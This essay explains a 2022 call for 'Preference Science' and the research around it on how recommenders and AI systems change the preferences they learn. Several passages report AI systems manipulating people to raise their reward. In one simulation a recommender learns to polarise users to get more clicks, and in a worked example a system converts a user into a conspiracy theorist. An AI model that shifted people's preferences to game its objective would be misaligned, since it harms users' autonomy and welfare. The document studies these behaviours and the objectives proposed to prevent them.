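# Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong's call for research on how AI changes preferences

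## How systems that learn preferences also change them

Many AI systems work by learning what people want. A music service uses a customer's past listening to choose the next songs, and an online shop uses past purchases to choose what to put on its front page. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed that much more capable machines should also learn human preferences and take them as their goal. In 2022 Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong objected that such systems also change the preferences they learn. Franklin and Ashton were at University College London, Gorman at the company Aligned AI and Armstrong at the University of Oxford.

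The objection appeared in two short papers. Ashton and Franklin (2022) described the problem in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, presented at SafeAI, an AI safety workshop held online in late February alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In March, Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) published a call for research, *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They argued that aligning AI with human preferences is "futile" as long as nobody acknowledges that AI can change those preferences, and proposed a research field, Preference Science, to study how this happens.

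### Learning what people want

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably prefers tea. Neither kind of evidence is fully reliable. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Choices can be irrational, and they also depend on what was available, as Ashton and Franklin noted in a follow-up paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, raises a similar concern in *Understanding online choices, preferences and welfare*, which considers cases where an online service's influence makes users' behaviour a poor guide to their wishes.

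Recommender systems predict what a user will choose or like and select what to show them. They mostly rely on revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour. A common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that a user will like what other users with similar behaviour or background liked. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely dropped systems that use users' own ratings, because those systems predict behaviour less well. The companies care about behaviour because they want users to click, buy and stay longer.

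Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general way to infer preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, and the machine finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error. The inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it, assuming the person is rational, or rational with some random error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the method in 1998 and later made it part of a proposal for safe AI.

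In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates that proposal as three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

The uncertainty is there for safety, as an example from Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) shows. A robot could book Harriet an expensive hotel room. It estimates the room's value to her at between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks first, she will approve the booking if she wants the room and stop it if she doesn't. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking is worth 18 on average, so the robot does better by leaving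 the decision to her. But the argument holds only if Harriet's answer is evidence of a wish that the robot did not create, because a robot that could make her fond of expensive hotels would get a yes every time.

Russell told Quanta Magazine that the two major challenges for his approach are that human behaviour is far from rational and that human preferences change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists among the open problems how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Ashton and Franklin started from his work, but they treated this problem, which he had left for later, as the first thing to sort out. In the slides for their talk, they trace the paper to a passage in *Human Compatible* about recommenders that learn to modify the user's mind to increase their own reward.

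### The feedback loop

The call for research draws on behavioural science, particularly the ideas of choice architecture and nudging. Choice architecture is the physical and social setting in which people act, including how options are presented. Nudging means changing that setting so that people behave differently, without removing options or forcing anyone, as when a canteen moves the fruit to the front of the counter. Practitioners defend nudging by saying that it only influences behaviour, and companies defend personalisation by saying that they are getting to know their customers. Both defences rest on the assumption that preferences stay the same. Ashton and Franklin criticise this in a slide heading: "Behaviour change accepted; preference change unacknowledged".

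Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and Armstrong argue that personalisation creates a feedback loop. A system infers people's preferences from their choices or ratings, then personalises what it shows them. What they see affects what they do, which over time affects what they like. Their new behaviour then goes back into the system as data.

Few people would dispute that what a screen shows affects behaviour; the advertising industry depends on it. The further claim that behaviour changes what people like needs support, and for this the 2022 papers rely on earlier psychological work, above all a 2008 article by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton on how actions create preferences as well as reveal them. Someone who takes up jogging because an app suggested it may come to enjoy jogging. If this never happened, a recommender could still influence what people click, but it would not change their tastes.

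If a recommender does change its users' preferences, its success becomes hard to interpret. According to the workshop paper's abstract, the system may have learned something about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective.

An invented example shows the difference between learning preferences and changing them. Of 100 people, 60 prefer football clips and 40 prefer cooking clips. Two recommenders each have to predict which clip a person will pick when offered both, and in the first month both predict football for everybody. System A never changes its prediction, but it fills the page with football, and each month half of the remaining cooking fans come to prefer football. System B identifies 20 of the cooking fans by the second month and 30 by the third, without changing anyone's taste.

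| Month | Correct predictions (A and B alike) | Original tastes A has right | Original tastes B has right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

An engineer who tracks accuracy sees the same improvement in both systems, even though system A has learned nothing about its users. The engineer might notice that A's users picked football more often as the months went by, but a World Cup could have had the same effect.

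Ashton and Franklin conclude in their slides that it becomes "impossible" to know whether a system is doing a good job or has changed its users so that it appears to be. The abstract uses "difficult", which is better, because an operator could give a random group of users an unpersonalised page and compare their tastes with everyone else's to get some idea of the system's effect. Ordinary click records don't include such a comparison group.

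### From exposure to liking

The example assumed that the cooking fans would come round, to make the arithmetic work. The workshop talk describes several ways real people's preferences might change. One is popularity bias, which starts in the data. A recommender shows popular items more often, so more people choose them, and they become more popular still. Engineers train and test the system on records from pages it has already arranged, so the test will not expose the problem. Economists studying competition have since described the same pattern. In *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) list popularity bias and homogeneity bias among the distortions that recommenders can generate, and add that the extent depends on the system's design and the data it receives.

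Popularity bias by itself affects what people see and click, but it needs a second mechanism to change their tastes. Ashton and Franklin point to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as one encounters them more often. Together, the two effects make users drift towards the same narrow set of content. Users also become easier to predict, which benefits the platform's owner whether or not anyone planned it.

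Their remaining evidence is choice blindness, people's failure to notice that what they got is not what they chose. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page back over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were now next to reversed statements.

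Participants noticed the reversal in 44% of the trials about principles and 50% of those about current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters, who did not know the original answers, judged the participants' explanations and found that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9.

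On the slides, Ashton and Franklin describe these people as altering their views to match the false record. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment measured. Hall and colleagues recorded what participants said moments later and then explained the trick to them, so nobody knows whether the new views would have lasted. Other experiments come closer to showing a change of preference. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report from earlier studies that people can show an increased preference for the option they had rejected, at least in the seconds after the swap. Recommenders do not usually forge their users' answers, so the nearest everyday equivalent may be a "because you like" label based on a wrong guess.

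None of these mechanisms requires a system that aims to change anyone. Ashton and Franklin also asked whether an AI system would have an incentive to do so, and pointed to a simulation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). In it, a learning algorithm made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a polarisation effect, in which an article from the opposing side made the user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%.

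For left-wing users the algorithm settled on a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out who the user was, then showed mostly right-wing articles, then switched to left-wing ones for the second half. For right-wing users it did the reverse. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user in the middle phase loses 0.3 expected clicks, but with 20 recommendations still to come, a lasting rise of 1.5 percentage points in the click rate makes up for that loss. The centrist user, whom the algorithm could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles.

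Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their simulation, using a much simplified form of a finding about social media users, so the results do not measure how strongly real people react. They do show that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will find such an effect and use it where one exists, even if the gain is small. Training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy, although a cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whatever source had done best, collected similar totals.

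### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

Suppose now that preferences never changed at all, and that a machine knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. It still could not work out what the person wants. Armstrong had proved this some years before the call, with Sören Mindermann. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of two hidden things: a reward function *R*, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). Their poker example fits in two lines:

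- Alice wants the money, judges from the cards that she is probably ahead, and calls.
- Alice wants Bob to win, judges from his confidence that he is probably ahead, and calls.

Opposite preferences can produce the same action. A general theorem shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The short proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

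Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that an observer cannot rule out such an absurd planner by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Reversing both parts of a reasonable account of a person, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and is correspondingly bad at getting it, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. They also argue, without proving it, that some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one, because a true account has to spell out every human bias in detail.

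People routinely infer one another's wishes from behaviour, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation could have supplied these. A machine also needs such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and they hope a small set will be enough.

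The result applies to recommenders. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases, and infers that they really like the product. The buyers may be rational and have wanted the product, or the advertisements may have overridden what they wanted. Both explanations fit every recorded purchase, so the system's designers have to decide beforehand which kinds of influence leave a person's choices trustworthy if the system is to choose between them.

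## The case for a science of preference change

Designers can't decide which influences to trust unless they know what those influences do to people. A change in behaviour can hide a change in preferences. A poster that gets office workers to take the stairs seems harmless if it affects only how they get upstairs. If a year later they have also come to dislike lifts, the poster has changed their preferences, and researchers who only count people on the stairs will miss it. Franklin and colleagues call preference change an "externality" of behaviour change, the economists' term for a side effect that a transaction doesn't account for. They conclude that nudging and personalisation can be much more manipulative than their defenders admit, and that nobody can judge these methods by their effects on behaviour alone.

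This doesn't make preference change bad in itself. People pick up tastes from friends, schools and practice, and mostly don't mind. Researchers in Preference Science would therefore also have to work out which changes are acceptable.

### What counts as a preference

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes someone like or dislike something. They want a definition that several disciplines can share. Economists usually treat a preference as a choice between options. Psychologists also ask how much a person likes a thing, and they distinguish a desire, which is for one object, from a preference, which compares two. The distinction matters because people often judge an object differently when they see it alone than beside an alternative.

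Franklin and colleagues draw on a model from behavioural science called COM-B, and count every part of its motivation component as preference. According to the model, a person will do something only if they are capable of it, have the opportunity, and are motivated, meaning that they want or need to do it more than anything else at that moment. Motivation has a reflective side, which includes attitudes, beliefs and goals, and an automatic side, which includes desires, emotional reactions and habits.

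They say that these states belong together because they are conative, meaning they concern how the world should be, whereas cognitive states concern how it is. But the material from behavioural science doesn't fit this distinction, because it includes beliefs about consequences, such as the belief that running prevents heart disease, which is about how the world is. On this definition, a doctor who corrects a patient's mistake about running may have changed a preference.

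In September 2022 Ashton and Franklin conceded that the term "preference" was "unconscionably vague", since it sometimes covers beliefs, moods and psychological traits as well as a ranking of options. They judged the vagueness tolerable for now, kept the definition, and left a finer taxonomy for later.

Franklin and colleagues' definition of preference is precise enough for arguing that people have overlooked preference change, but not for running an experiment. Suppose that after a month on a video app, users rate cooking clips higher, click on them no more often than before, and habitually open the app at breakfast. One researcher could cite the ratings as evidence that their preferences have changed, another could cite the clicks as evidence that they haven't, and the definition doesn't settle who is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by saying in advance whether they are measuring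 ratings, choices or habits, and reporting each separately. But "preference" would then refer to a group of measurements rather than the single concept that Franklin and colleagues wanted.

### The causal framework

The call's framework has four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability means physical and psychological skill, including knowledge and willpower. Choice architecture includes other people's behaviour and opinions, as well as opportunities such as time and location, which COM-B treats separately. Nine arrows connect the four parts. The table uses the invented example of Maya, a football fan whose video app starts showing her guitar lessons.

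| Arrow | What happens to Maya |
|---|---|
| Choice architecture → behaviour | The app puts a guitar lesson at the top of the page, and she watches it. |
| Behaviour → choice architecture | The app records this and shows her more lessons the next day. |
| Choice architecture → capability | The lessons are slow and clear, so she learns more than she would from a book. |
| Behaviour → capability | She practises and gets better. |
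| Capability → behaviour | Chords now come easily, so she plays more often. |
| Capability → preference | She enjoys playing more because it is less of a struggle. |
| Choice architecture → preference | Admiring comments under the videos make the guitar more attractive to her. |
| Behaviour → preference | After weeks of lessons, she comes to like guitar music. |
| Preference → behaviour | She starts searching for guitar videos herself. |

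Three of these arrows lead into preference, so an observer who sees only that Maya now likes the guitar can't tell whether the comments, her growing skill or the hours she spent caused the change. That is a good reason to run experiments that vary one factor at a time. Her preference, in turn, affects her skills and surroundings only through what she does.

Franklin and colleagues call the framework preliminary, and they say little about how strong any effect is or how long it takes. The direction of the predicted effect can also be wrong in a particular case. They expect people, on average, to prefer activities that they find easier. But Ariely (2009), in *HBR Breakthrough Ideas for 2009*, recalls that American housewives resisted instant cake mixes in the 1950s until manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg. In his own research, he found that labour makes people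 fonder of what they produce, so Maya might love the guitar because it was hard.

### Which changes people would accept

Whether Maya has anything to complain about depends partly on what she thinks of her new taste. Franklin and colleagues use the term meta-preference for a preference about one's own preferences. Their examples include people who notice their own sexist or racist instincts and wish they didn't have them. Meta-preferences also bear on self-control, because they concern which of two conflicting wishes a person should follow and how much to give up for it. Franklin and colleagues say a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

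Many philosophers and economists prefer to appeal to idealised preferences, those a person would have with full information, careful reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. They point out that someone may feel her real wishes come out in the emotional parts of her life, and cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. So to say what is in her best interests, we must first know which of her preferences she wants to count.

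The objection is stronger against some of the conditions than others. Almost anyone who wants a thing has a reason to want correct information about it, whatever their temperament. There is no similarly general reason to want calm reflection, so the objection works against that condition.

People also care about how they came to want something. Maya might be glad she likes the guitar but still be angry if the app had used subliminal images to make her like it. Franklin and colleagues call this concern a preference-change preference. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influences interfere with autonomy because they keep a person from correctly understanding why she has a preference. His account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

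For practical guidance the authors turn to the literature on nudging:

- Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice.
- Richard Thaler, an economist, recommends "nudge, not sludge": make beneficial behaviour easy, and remove obstacles that serve the company at the customer's expense, such as a needlessly long cancellation form. Sunstein adds that organisations should audit themselves for sludge.
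- Libertarian paternalism, which Thaler and Sunstein developed together, permits influence that avoids coercion and material incentives and helps people towards goals they already have.

In their abstract, Franklin and colleagues announce a distinction between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. This guidance doesn't supply one, because the tests can give conflicting results. Take an app that automatically plays a Spanish lesson every morning for a user who has said she wants to learn Spanish. Thaler and a libertarian paternalist would presumably both approve, but autoplay hardly engages her capacity for reflection. The libertarian paternalist's test also assumes that an influence can steer behaviour without changing a person's goals, which is the assumption Franklin and colleagues set out to challenge. Thaler's test needs an account of the user's best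 interests, which on their own argument depends on her meta-preferences.

There is also a gap between what scholars recommend and what users want. Franklin and colleagues treat the scholars' guidance as a set of preference-change preferences, but a scholar's recommendation is evidence of that scholar's view, and it would take a survey to find out whether users share it. At the end of the call, they leave it to Preference Science, the field they want to found, to work out when preference change is ethically appropriate and legally permissible.

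### The research they ask for

Franklin and colleagues mainly call for experiments in which preference is the dependent variable. Researchers would change people's capability, behaviour or choice architecture in a controlled way and measure whether their preferences shift as predicted. Simulations would test hypotheses about the mechanisms of preference change, provided that their assumptions about people are valid. The authors also want researchers to use existing knowledge from marketing, law, philosophy and the other relevant disciplines.

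Franklin and colleagues point out that researchers inside technology companies are well placed to do this work, because their employers own the user data and can change an interface quickly. Those companies also profit from the changes, and outsiders may never see the results. They therefore ask for ethical and legal protocols for anything that amounts to behavioural experimentation, including commercial work, and want the ethics of user manipulation to be a core part of engineers' formal training.

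### Does choosing something make people like it?

Psychologists have studied one of the nine arrows, the one from behaviour to preference, for seventy years. The call relies here on Ariely and Norton (2008), who argue in *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences* that people often act for trivial reasons and then mistake the act for evidence of a lasting taste. In one experiment they describe, participants first said whether they would pay a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then bid for the goods in an auction. People with higher numbers bid more for wine. Ariely and Norton call the longer-term result "self-herding", in which people follow their own past behaviour as they might follow a crowd. A video's position on a page is a trivial reason of this kind for watching it.

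Franklin et al. leave open whether the wine becomes more enjoyable or the buyer only misremembers how much she enjoys it. A company doesn't need to know which is true to predict her purchases, but the difference matters to the buyer because in the second case she keeps paying more for the same pleasure.

Much of the other evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that having given up something good causes discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, so people revise their opinion of it.

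Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. As an invented example, suppose that people's real liking for a film is equally likely to be 6 or 8, and that each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. Two films that both get a 7 may then be two 6s, two 8s, or one of each. In the mixed pairs, which make up half the total, people choose the 8. The chosen films therefore have an average real value of 7.5 and the rejected films 6.5. When people rate the films again, the average rating rises from 7 to 7.5 for the chosen films and falls from 7 to 6.5 for the rejected ones, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

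In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) reproduced the effect in a computer simulation with fixed preferences. The false change was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts for a real change. Experimenters can estimate the size of the error by having some participants choose only after they have rated everything twice, so the choice can't have affected either rating. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of conventional studies had put it at 0.61.

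Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in the mathematical proof behind Chen and Risen's criticism. Under the proof's assumptions, fixed preferences don't always produce the misleading pattern and can produce the reverse. But the proof does hold when the two items start with identical ratings, as in the film example, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should abandon the old design. The best reply to the criticism is a meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, which pooled 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that journals' preference for positive results explained it.

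One of the corrected designs is especially relevant to recommenders. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to pick left or right. In fact, only nonsense characters appeared. The screen then showed two destinations and marked the one the participant had supposedly chosen. Participants later rated these destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings stayed the same. If this carries over to videos, clicking on a clip will increase a user's liking for it more than having the app play it automatically. However, the sample was small, and the difference between chosen and rejected destinations fell short of the usual threshold for statistical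 significance.

Acting under instruction can change attitudes too, at least when the act takes some effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 2024 study by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues in which 39 laboratories tested nearly 4,900 people. Most of the laboratories had students write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. These students became more favourable to the increase than a control group, whether or not the experimenters had given them a choice. This result counts against dissonance theory, which predicts a larger shift in people who felt free to refuse, but it supports the claim that behaviour can change preferences. The students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

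The evidence is weaker where money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, object that most experiments use hypothetical choices between vaguely described options, and measure liking when economists care about what people choose next. In their own experiment, participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was clearly better or worse. One target paid £4.70 with a 32% probability and £1.50 otherwise, and a worse alternative might pay £4.50 instead of £4.70. Participants offered worse alternatives therefore chose the targets, and those offered better ones rejected them. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people in the analysis, those who had earlier chosen the eight targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them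 picked them 6.02 times.

The study was large enough to detect a small effect, so choosing by itself probably does little to people's taste for simple gambles. But someone learns nothing about herself by taking the lottery that obviously pays more, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test choices that involve a real trade-off. Choosing between foods does seem to shift later choices. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) best predicted people's next choices by assuming that an item gains value when chosen and loses value when rejected.

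How long such changes last is uncertain. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, report finding the change again two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this, because participants in the comparison condition made their choices three years after the others, so the two sets of choices may have differed in how erratic they were. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, note that the effect peaks while people are deciding and then partly fades. They suggest that a hard choice makes people consider things they had ignored. Someone who finds a chocolate bar and an orange equally tasty may start to think about health, choose the orange, and rate it higher afterwards because health is still on her mind.

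On balance, choosing seems to create some liking, though the effect is modest and nobody has shown that it lasts. Franklin and colleagues wrote twelve years after Chen and Risen and don't mention the dispute. Their argument still holds, because they also cite other work and a recommender can influence the same person thousands of times. The experiments they propose would need to test whether these small effects add up, since a single choice in a laboratory can't show that.

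### Judging welfare when preferences move

Economists commonly judge a change by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if the change also alters those preferences. Suppose the app has moved Maya's evenings from football to guitar. She used to value an evening of football at 10 and an evening of guitar at 4, and now values them at 3 and 8. She has lost 6 an evening by her old preferences and gained 5 by her new ones. Collecting more data about Maya won't settle which set to use.

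Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls the subject a "blind spot" for economics that causes problems for both explaining what people do and recommending policy. Economists have ways of handling choices that go against a person's interests. *How are preferences revealed?* (2008) separates revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests, and lists marketing by third parties among the reasons the two differ. It also discusses six ways of identifying normative preferences, including asking people and looking at what they choose once they have plenty of experience. These methods work best when a person's interests are stable and her choices fail to reflect them. After a year on the app, Maya is an experienced user who will say that she prefers the guitar, so both methods would treat that preference as normative, whatever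 the app had done to her. Hargreaves Heap's own answer draws on philosophy and politics, which are close to the disciplines that Franklin and colleagues want economists to work with.

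## Rival answers to AI that can change preferences

An app designer faces the economists' problem before the app has changed anyone. She must give the app an objective, a rule for scoring how well it is doing, and that rule determines whether the app is judged by Maya's old preferences or her new ones. Since 2021, researchers have proposed objectives under which a system can't raise its score by changing its users' preferences. Others doubt that any objective can solve the problem.

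### Taking away the gain

In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should serve the preferences its user would have had if she had never used it. Ashton and Franklin accept that this removes the incentive to manipulate. A recommender scored on clicks can raise its score by making the user easier to please, but changing her preferences would not raise its score if it were judged by the ones she would have had without it.

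Two related proposals followed in 2022. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Everitt traced the causal path by which a system's actions change preferences, and stopped the algorithm from using anything on that path as a means to a higher score. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell instead penalised a recommender for shifting preferences "unnaturally". Few users would want a video company to decide which tastes are good for people, and all three proposals are attractive because they don't require anyone to make that decision.

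But someone has to decide what "natural" means. According to Ashton and Franklin, the penalty proposal counts a shift as natural if the user would have undergone it when shown a random selection of recommendations. This definition is practical because a company can produce such a selection, but it doesn't remove influence. If most of the videos on a platform are about football, most of a random selection will be too, and mere exposure will shift users' preferences toward football. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a different baseline, which is what would happen if the system did nothing. That is no easier to apply to a news feed, which has to show something. In their example, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

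A system can also change people's preferences without being rewarded for it. The recommender that filled its page with football would have converted the cooking fans even without a reward for doing so. Carroll and colleagues point out that work on removing incentives tends to assume such side effects are fairly harmless, and that this assumption fails for Farquhar's own simulated recommender.

An AI system that serves the preferences a person would have had without it can even push him into something he will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Without the system, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. Because the system serves that ambition, it will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he has come to loathe it.

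Ashton and Franklin's simpler objection is that some people like the way a recommender changes them. Causal analysis can show that the app gave Maya her taste for the guitar, but not whether she welcomes it. A defender might accept losing these welcome changes in a video app, since most of its users aren't trying to improve themselves. The loss is harder to accept in a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

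### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender has to learn its users' meta-preferences. They sort the possibilities into a table:

| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure, such as enjoying a film and wishing one didn't | Guilty hatred, such as disliking exercise and disliking that about oneself |

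A record of clicks may show what a person likes now, but it can't show what she wants to like in the future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. Someone with a guilty pleasure may be content to keep it. So a recommender can do wrong by causing a change the user didn't want or by keeping her stuck with a taste she hoped to lose.

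Their remedy is to ask for the user's consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her beforehand whether she was comfortable with that change, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her preferences. If it has inferred from her viewing that she likes 1970s musicals, and she says she doesn't, it can treat that viewing as an anomaly.

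The second suggestion looks easy to build. The first requires forecasts, whereas a film board needs to know only what is in the film. A single clip probably changes very little, and a user who agreed to each of a thousand clips might never have agreed to their combined effect. The designer could ask about the general direction of change instead, but the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. A company that writes its own consent questions can word them to make a yes more likely.

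Ashton and Franklin admit that requiring consent would not end manipulation, because a recommender could change the meta-preferences first. Suppose Maya wishes she watched less, and an app scored on viewing time shows her clip after clip mocking people who worry about screens. Once she stops minding, she will sincerely agree to watch more. She could have a further preference that protects her meta-preference, and Ashton and Franklin allow any number of such levels. But the app might change each new preference too, so adding levels does not solve the problem.

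The best reply is that higher-level preferences are harder to change. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, which might take something like a chronic illness to change. This is plausible for restaurants, but it is weaker evidence about software that adapts to one person over several years, and Ashton and Franklin leave that case as a question for research.

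### When the judge changes too

Carroll and colleagues, with Russell again among the authors, give the problem a mathematical form. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts step by step, the machine picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) lets the scoring change as well. It has five parts:

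- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ.
- *A*, the actions open to the machine.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person gives this step when in cognitive state θ.

In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or turns him back. The two Bobs score these actions differently:

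| | System exposes Bob | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the Bob who exists at each step scores that step, which is roughly how a recommender that learns from clicks works. Over two steps, constant exposure scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, exposure scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. The original Bob would have scored three steps of exposure at −300.

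Judging every outcome by Bob's original preferences protects him only because the system learned them before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he were already one at that point, a system following the same rule would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

They then give another example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the other system to convert Bob, yet no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants, but here the designer can't tell which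 version of the person to serve even when they know exactly what each version wants.

One could answer that a better model would include whatever makes Bob's conversion wrong. Carroll and colleagues grant that a designer can fix a simple example this way, but they doubt that anyone could do it for a social media platform, where every item shown may nudge a user towards some hobby or political party.

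They compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Who scores each step | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Makes Derek a poet |
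| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with the system looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

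A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change Bob's preferences, because the reward for doing so comes later. But it will choose clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust afterwards. This is partly why YouTube explored systems that look further ahead. Some systems also look further ahead than their designers intend. If engineers train a recommender to pick the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keep retraining it on the results, it can end up planning the whole session.

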